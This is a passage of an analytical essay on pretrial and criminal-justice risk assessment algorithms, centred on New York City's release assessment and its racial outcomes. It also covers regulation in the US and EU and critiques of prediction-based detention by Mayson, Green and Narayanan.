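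Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A wider index of harm, based on six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant. The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a summary of the family's history, which gave them more time to consider the new allegation. The social workers knew that the algorithm had no access to that allegation.

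This comes closer than any of the courtroom studies to the cooperation Ludwig and Mullainathan hope for. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate relies on modelling because the law did not allow them to test an algorithm without human oversight. The setting may explain much of the success. The social workers decided in groups of about five, knew what went into the score, and had important information that it lacked. A bail judge usually decides alone, within minutes, and may not know which facts the score already includes.

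### New York City's release assessment

Ludwig and Mullainathan's main example of a well-built tool is one their own colleagues helped create. The research firm Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, headed by Ludwig, led the work. They worked with the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, a non-profit that interviews people before their first court hearing, and the design firm ideas42. The mayor's office supported the project. Courts in Manhattan began using the tool on 12 November 2019, and the other boroughs followed within three weeks.

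Everyone starts with 25 points and loses some for each sign that they might miss court. A person loses 3 points for a pending case, 3 for having no phone and 2 for having spent less than three years at their last two addresses. Someone with all three would score 17. With that score, the tool would recommend release on recognizance for a misdemeanour or nonviolent felony, but "consider all options" for a violent felony. The judge sees how the points add up and can correct a mistake during the hearing.

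Ludwig and Mullainathan write that the team used machine learning to estimate these weights. But the builders' technical report, *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment* (Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York, 2020), describes a form of logistic regression, which they chose over "more opaque machine learning techniques" so that people could understand the result. The method is therefore close to that of the Public Safety Assessment. The new tool predicted only slightly better than the 2003 tool it replaced. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking everyone perfectly by risk, the old tool scored 0.670 and the new one 0.677 on cases from 2014.

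The main change was in the thresholds, which were now set to recommend release for as many people as possible without raising the expected number of missed court dates above the city's existing level. Ludwig and Mullainathan say the city government set the thresholds, but Fox and Peterson (2020), in *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, an early evaluation by the Criminal Justice Agency, credit the strategy to the research partnership, which included Ludwig's team. A single threshold for all charges would have raised the projected number of missed court dates by 41 percent among people accused of violent felonies, so the partnership chose a separate threshold for each level of charge.

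The table below shows rates of release on recognizance. It reproduces Ludwig and Mullainathan's comparison of the old tool's recommendations, the new tool's recommendations and judges' decisions with the new tool, and adds judges' 2014 decisions from the technical report.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Gap in favour of white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool's recommendations, 2014 | 31.7% | 41.1% | 9.4 points |
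| Judges' decisions, 2014 | 62.7% | 70.3% | 7.6 points |
| New tool's recommendations, 2019–20 | 83.9% | 83.5% | −0.4 points |
| Judges' decisions, 2019–20 | 69.4% | 72.0% | 2.6 points |

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that the new tool's nearly equal recommendations show that a careful builder can achieve statistical parity as well as calibration. They blame the judges for the gap that reappeared in the decisions. But the 2014 row shows that judges were already releasing about twice as many Black defendants as the old tool recommended, so the large increase in release recommendations did not bring a comparable increase in releases. The racial gap in judges' decisions was also smaller under the new tool than in 2014.

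None of this isolates the tool's effect. On 1 January 2020, seven weeks after the launch, New York State abolished bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies, which would have increased release under any tool. The pandemic then halted the assessments on 17 March, when about 60 percent of the cases were still open. The mix of defendants had probably changed as well. When the builders applied the new tool to older cases, they projected a 4.3-point difference between racial and ethnic groups, whereas the groups were nearly equal in 2019–20.

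The judges' figures also leave out supervised release, in which the defendant goes free but must stay in contact with a programme. Fox and Peterson report that judges chose this for 14.7 percent of Black defendants and 15.5 percent of white defendants. Including it raises the share released without bail to 84.1 percent for Black defendants and 87.5 percent for white defendants, so the judges were less restrictive than they appear in the table.

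### Recommendations and decisions from 2021 to 2023

Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) examine a much longer record in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, a report from the research group Data Collaborative for Justice. It covers 251,917 arraignments, the hearings at which judges decide on pretrial release. The tool recommended release on recognizance for 87 percent of Black people, 88 percent of Hispanic people and 85 percent of white people. When the tool recommended it, judges granted it in 83 percent of misdemeanour cases, but in only 51 percent of nonviolent felony cases and 30 percent of violent felony cases. For violent felonies, the rate had been 44 percent in early 2020, before the pandemic.

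Judges rarely overruled the tool when it advised against release on recognizance. In violent felony cases, they followed that advice 96 percent of the time. By contrast, the judges Angelova and colleagues studied were much more willing to overrule advice to detain than advice to release. The tool also had not made the city's courts consistent. In nonviolent felony cases, Bronx judges followed 72 percent of release recommendations, while judges in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed around 40 percent.

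The racial gap was widest where judges had the most freedom to set bail. In violent felony cases with a release recommendation, they released 26 percent of Black people and 43 percent of white people on recognizance. This 17-point gap shrank to 9 points after the researchers controlled for charge, criminal history, housing and other recorded factors. Goh and colleagues argue that judges gave too much weight to old warrants, convictions and unstable housing, all of which the score already included. If so, part of the gap came from counting the same facts twice. The remaining 9 points could reflect racial bias or differences in the charges, because the data grouped robbery, sex offences, homicide and kidnapping together.

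Goh and colleagues don't know whether the judges looked at the recommendations. A judge who never read them would still agree with many of them, particularly in misdemeanour cases, where release is normal. The 30 percent figure therefore measures how often judges and the tool reached the same answer, and some of the disagreements may not have been overrides. Prosecutors' requests for bail may also have influenced the judges, which the study was not designed to measure.

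State law complicates the comparison further. Judges must choose whatever conditions are necessary to bring the defendant back to court, and may not set bail because someone seems dangerous. But they must also consider a list of factors, some of which the tool omits. Since 2022 these have included any history of using or possessing a gun and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. This may help explain why judges followed only 11 percent of release recommendations in violent felony cases involving weapons, even though earlier research by the same group linked felony weapons charges to better court attendance. The judges may have been applying the statute as they understood it, or protecting the public in a way it does not allow.

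Goh and colleagues base their argument that judges are too strict largely on how many released people return to court. Among released people with a perfect score of 25, 96 percent attended every court date, but judges granted release on recognizance to only 39 percent of people with that score who faced a violent felony charge. The attendance figure is subject to the selective labels problem, however, because it excludes everyone who stayed in jail. It seems unlikely that judges had good reason to expect flight in so many of these cases, but measuring how often they did would require a comparison like the one Angelova and colleagues made.

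## Can regulation fix bad algorithms, and what do critics say?

Ludwig and Mullainathan say that so many builders leave these problems unsolved because "they have not had to" solve them. Criminal justice agencies often buy their algorithms from outside vendors, who know more about the product than the buyer and may want different things from it. An agency that can't tell a good tool from a bad one has little reason to pay more for the good one, so vendors gain little by testing their tools.

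A vendor may also solve the wrong problem. Agencies often use predictions of new crime to decide who gets a place on a social programme, but the people at highest risk aren't necessarily the ones it would help most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has 100 places. Of 100 high-risk people, 60 would reoffend without the programme and 58 with it. Of 100 medium-risk people, 30 would reoffend without it and 20 with it. Filling the places by risk score would prevent 2 people from reoffending, while giving them to the medium-risk group would prevent 10. Even if the risk score is accurate, the agency also needs an estimate of the programme's effect on each kind of person.

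In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) gives a similar example from education. A student struggling with the coursework and one planning to leave to start a company may be equally likely to drop out, but only the first would gain much from academic help.

Agencies may find it hard to tell a vendor what they want. Narayanan, a computer scientist, draws on a 1959 paper by Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials usually discover what they value by choosing between actual policies, rather than agreeing on their values first and then looking for a policy to match. An algorithm needs its goal in advance, so the vendor's engineers may end up choosing it, and they may pick whatever is easiest to program. Ludwig and Mullainathan advise starting from a model of the decision-maker's aims, but the agency may not know those aims until it sees what a draft tool recommends.

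Better information would not help a buyer who doesn't care whether the tool works. Narayanan suspects that such buyers are common in hiring. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One video tool gave the same candidate a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Employers may still buy such tools to save money and to have a legal defence. It is unknown whether courts buy for similar reasons, but the example shows that an audit limited to bias can make a useless product look credible.

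### Testing, audits and discrimination law

Ludwig and Mullainathan want algorithms properly evaluated before agencies use them. They compare algorithms with medicines and medical devices, which they say the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to test in a series of randomised trials. That is broadly right for new drugs but wrong for most devices. Most devices that the agency reviews reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, often without a clinical trial. Many AI products that read medical scans were cleared this way. Only the standard for drugs supports the article's argument, because if courts adopted the rule for devices, a vendor could win approval for a new risk assessment tool by showing that it resembled an old one, even if nobody had tested the old one properly.

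Randomised trials are possible in criminal justice. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite one of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will occur. The tool helped to reduce crime without increasing total arrests or changing the racial mix of the people arrested. The single-judge trial of the Public Safety Assessment showed that courts can run them too. When the judge sees recommendations only in randomly chosen cases, researchers don't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved, so the selective labels problem largely disappears. Researchers can also learn how judges use the tool, which they can't do by checking its predictions.

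Their second demand is access to the data and the predictor, so that outsiders can audit the algorithm for fairness. An auditor with this access can run the algorithm on thousands of cases, change it and run it again. Auditing people is much harder; to detect discrimination in hiring, for example, researchers have to run elaborate experiments with résumés. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that employers' behaviour has changed little in the two decades since the best-known results of these experiments appeared.

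An audit that examines only the scores would still miss any unfairness that arises when judges use the tool. Narayanan cites Megan Stevenson's finding that risk assessment in Kentucky benefited white defendants more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within the same county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups.

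The third demand is for discrimination law that suits algorithms. Existing law tries to stop people from considering race at all, because nobody can see whether a person used it for a good purpose or a bad one. An auditor can see how race affects an algorithm's score, and an algorithm that considers race can sometimes correct for biased arrest records. Ludwig and Mullainathan don't say how a court would separate corrective uses of race from harmful ones. Legislators also couldn't settle the matter alone, because the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection limits how government may use race.

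Accuracy may not be the only consideration. O'Flaherty, Sethi and Williams (2024), in *The nature, detection, and avoidance of harmful discrimination in criminal justice*, argue that discrimination can be demeaning even when it serves a legitimate purpose, and that this harm must be counted. Discrimination can also undermine that purpose, for instance by making witnesses less willing to cooperate. On this view, a race-specific threshold could do harm even if it improved predictions.

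The article does not say who would approve a tool, how much better than judges it would have to be, who would pay for the trial or what would happen to tools already in use. It also does not say whether a county that changes its release threshold would need a new test, even though such a change can affect more defendants than a small gain in accuracy. The article does not call for a right to appeal, which Narayanan considers essential, along with explanations. He thinks agencies resist both because they require staff, which reduces the savings from automation.

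### Rules in the United States and Europe

Some American states already had some regulation of this kind when Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote, though their paper doesn't discuss it. A 2019 Idaho law opens the data and records behind pretrial tools to public inspection and bars builders from using trade secrecy to withhold them from a defendant. A California law passed the same year requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools at least every three years. New York's 2020 bail reform requires pretrial tools, such as the New York City release assessment, to be free from racial discrimination and regularly revalidated, with the studies and underlying data available on request.

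These laws meet much of the demand for access. They do less for evaluation, because a validation study normally checks whether people with higher scores have worse outcomes. A tool can pass that check and still have no effect on judges' decisions, or make them worse. None of the three laws requires a randomised trial, and New York's ban on discrimination could make race-aware prediction harder to defend.

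Federal rules mostly concern the federal government's own systems. The First Step Act of 2018 requires the Justice Department to review and validate its risk assessment system for federal prisoners every year. As part of the review, the department must check for unwarranted differences in reoffending between prisoners from different demographic groups who have the same classification, which is close to a test of calibration. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before deploying it, but this does not bind state courts, which hear most criminal cases.

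The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime using objective, verifiable facts. Law enforcement tools that assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis count as high-risk, a category with requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for these tools. Narayanan calls the Act's approach to accountability comprehensive, but thinks it could end in "compliance theater".

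### Would a well-built tool be just?

Many people doubt that any of this would be enough. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a 2018 Pew survey in which 58 percent of American adults said algorithms would always be biased and 56 percent found their use in decisions such as parole unacceptable. They also quote the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, who predicted that risk assessment tools would worsen the racial imbalance in prisons. They answer that these critics are describing badly built tools. Three other critics make arguments that would apply to a well-built tool, though none of them is replying to the article. Two wrote before it appeared, and the third, Narayanan, discusses the 2018 New York study.

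Mayson (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out*, argues that the problem is prediction itself. Every forecast assumes that the future will resemble the past. If police arrested Black people more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will give Black people higher scores, whether a person or an algorithm makes it. Removing inputs correlated with race makes the forecast less accurate. Adjusting the scores to match actual offending requires knowing how much crime each group commits, which researchers generally don't know.

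Green (2020), in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*, separates two sources of unequal scores. Records can be biased, as when police arrest innocent people in one neighbourhood, and there can be a real difference in reoffending that past oppression helped to create. Ludwig and Mullainathan's example of false arrests concerns only biased records. Even with perfect records, the real difference would still produce unequal scores, and a builder could equalise them only by making the predictions less faithful to the data.

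Mayson does not want to return to unaided judges, however. Judges consider much the same criminal records as the tools do, add their own biases and may not know why someone seemed dangerous. Rejecting algorithms, in her words, is "to discard the precise mirror for the cloudy one". She therefore already accepts Ludwig and Mullainathan's main reply to their critics, that judges predict too and are harder to audit. That reply is a good answer to anyone who would abolish the tools and leave judges to make the same predictions alone.

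It is a less complete defence of current practice, because American courts add the tool to the judge's own assessment. Mayson warns that combining the two is likely to compound the racial disparities of both. The early New York City figures are a partial exception, since the racial gap there came from the judges and not the tool. But that result is from one city, where the tool recommended release at a very high rate. A tool that recommended detention more often might produce a larger gap.

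She proposes predicting only serious crime, and only where the data represent it fairly. Where they don't, she argues, the state should not detain people based on a prediction. She also wants the state to respond to risk with support instead of restraint where possible. An agency that did this would face the problem of the social programme again, because it could not determine from a risk score alone whom the support would help.

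### Easy to repair, easy to misuse

The claim that algorithms are easier to fix than people also needs some qualification. New York City's 2003 tool showed signs of miscalibration by race, but the city kept it for 16 years. Changing the formula was technically simple, but someone had to notice the fault, pay for a replacement and persuade the courts to use it. Mayson lists such entrenchment among the dangers peculiar to algorithms, along with how much harm one bad formula can do when many courts use it.

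Officials can also adjust a tool for the worse. Green describes how New Jersey released several defendants on gun charges who were then rearrested. Under pressure from the state attorney general's office, the courts changed the tool to recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its own tool to recommend detention in every case. Both examples support Ludwig and Mullainathan's view that human choices determine what an algorithm does, but they also show that a government can use the "equity knobs" to detain more people.

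Some of Green's complaints are about faults that a careful builder could fix. For example, a court that starts sending text-message reminders will have fewer missed court dates, so a tool trained on older cases will overestimate the risk. Retraining it on newer cases would solve this. But Green argues that the main dangers "are not the result of poor implementation", which contradicts the article's fourth premise. A tool that sorts defendants by risk treats danger as a property of individuals, and it directs attention towards whom to jail and away from improving housing, health care and employment, which might reduce crime across a whole community.

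Green also fears that a fairer procedure will make an unjust system look legitimate. He cites the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which introduced mandatory guidelines to reduce the racial disparities caused by judges' discretion. The guidelines moved much of that discretion to prosecutors, and both imprisonment and racial disparities increased. This shows that a procedural reform can backfire, but not that risk assessment tools have prevented larger reforms. Narayanan, who shares many of Green's concerns, notes that scholars often make such claims, which are hard to test. The objection also depends partly on the goal of reform. Green judges each measure by whether it reduces the country's reliance on prison, so a tool that makes jailing decisions more accurate without reducing the number of people jailed achieves little by his standard.

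### Jail for a predicted crime

Narayanan points out that even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, courts would still be using it to help decide whether to lock people up for what they might do. Some philosophers and legal scholars call this "precrime" and object that it fails to treat people as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. Narayanan says the practice deserves debate but does not say whether it is justified.

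Judges predict too, but that does not answer this objection, which applies equally to a judge who jails someone on a hunch. Better accuracy reduces the number of people jailed by mistake, but it cannot justify preventive detention. The objection is much weaker when a court uses a tool to release people it would otherwise have jailed. Someone who opposes all preventive detention could still welcome a large fall in the jailed population, like the one in the New York simulations.

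The New York study leaves society to decide how much crime would justify how much detention. Narayanan reports that Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson later tried to measure this trade-off by asking people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending different lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short stay in jail does grave harm, so only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool could identify people who posed such a risk. Survey answers about hypothetical crimes are a rough guide to policy, but if the conclusion is even roughly right, many detention thresholds are too low, and a more accurate tool with the same threshold would still jail too many people.

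### Citations and later work

RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, lists 20 works that cite Ludwig and Mullainathan's article. Several concern crime and the courts, including studies of parole boards after the September 11 attacks and of heat and law enforcement. Others are about hotel pricing, tax evasion in Norway and Zillow's house price estimates. Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski cite the article in a 2025 paper on choosing between two treatments when the predictions or the decision threshold may be wrong. RePEc focuses on economics, so its list probably understates the article's reach. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on identifying potential harms before anyone develops an AI system, also cites it.

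*An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022), which cites the article on omitted payoff bias, is one of the closest applications. Laqueur and Copus trained an algorithm on 4,168 men whom New York's parole board released between 2012 and 2015 to predict arrests within three years. They then simulated the board releasing the men with the lowest predicted risk first. They estimated that even if the prisoners it had refused were twice as dangerous as predicted, the board could have more than doubled its release rate and eliminated racial disparities in release without increasing the arrest rate.

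The selective labels problem is severe here because the board refused most applicants. Laqueur and Copus could not use the lenient-judge test because they didn't know which board members had heard each case. Instead they looked at 6,784 men who left prison when their sentences expired, after the board had refused them parole. The algorithm predicted these men's arrests accurately overall, though it slightly underestimated arrests for violent crime. Checking predictions against these men's actual outcomes gives stronger evidence than making an assumption about missing outcomes, but the men were released later and under different conditions than parolees.

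Omitted payoff bias remains a difficulty. The board may also consider rehabilitation and whether a prisoner has served enough time for the crime, so some apparent mistakes may reflect other aims. Laqueur and Copus accept this and treat their estimate as a judgment on the law as well as on the board. They say they are not proposing to use their algorithm to guide parole decisions. It is used only to evaluate the board and never gives a prisoner a score, which avoids much of the concern about jailing people on a formula's prediction. But the evaluation still uses risk as the standard for a good decision.

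Ludwig and Mullainathan have since taken their ideas beyond criminal justice in a 2025 book chapter, "Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium", written with Sophia Pink and Ashesh Rambachan. Reflective equilibrium is a philosophical term for the state people reach by revising their principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree.

An earlier article with Rambachan, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms" (2024), makes a more direct economic case by comparing the benefits of algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education with their net cost to the government. In every example, the algorithm more than paid for itself, which economists record as an infinite return on public money. The three economists called for much more spending on developing algorithms and testing them carefully, but did not conclude that governments should necessarily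 expand these programmes. For bail, the testing would have to include judges, because a prediction saves money only if they act on it.
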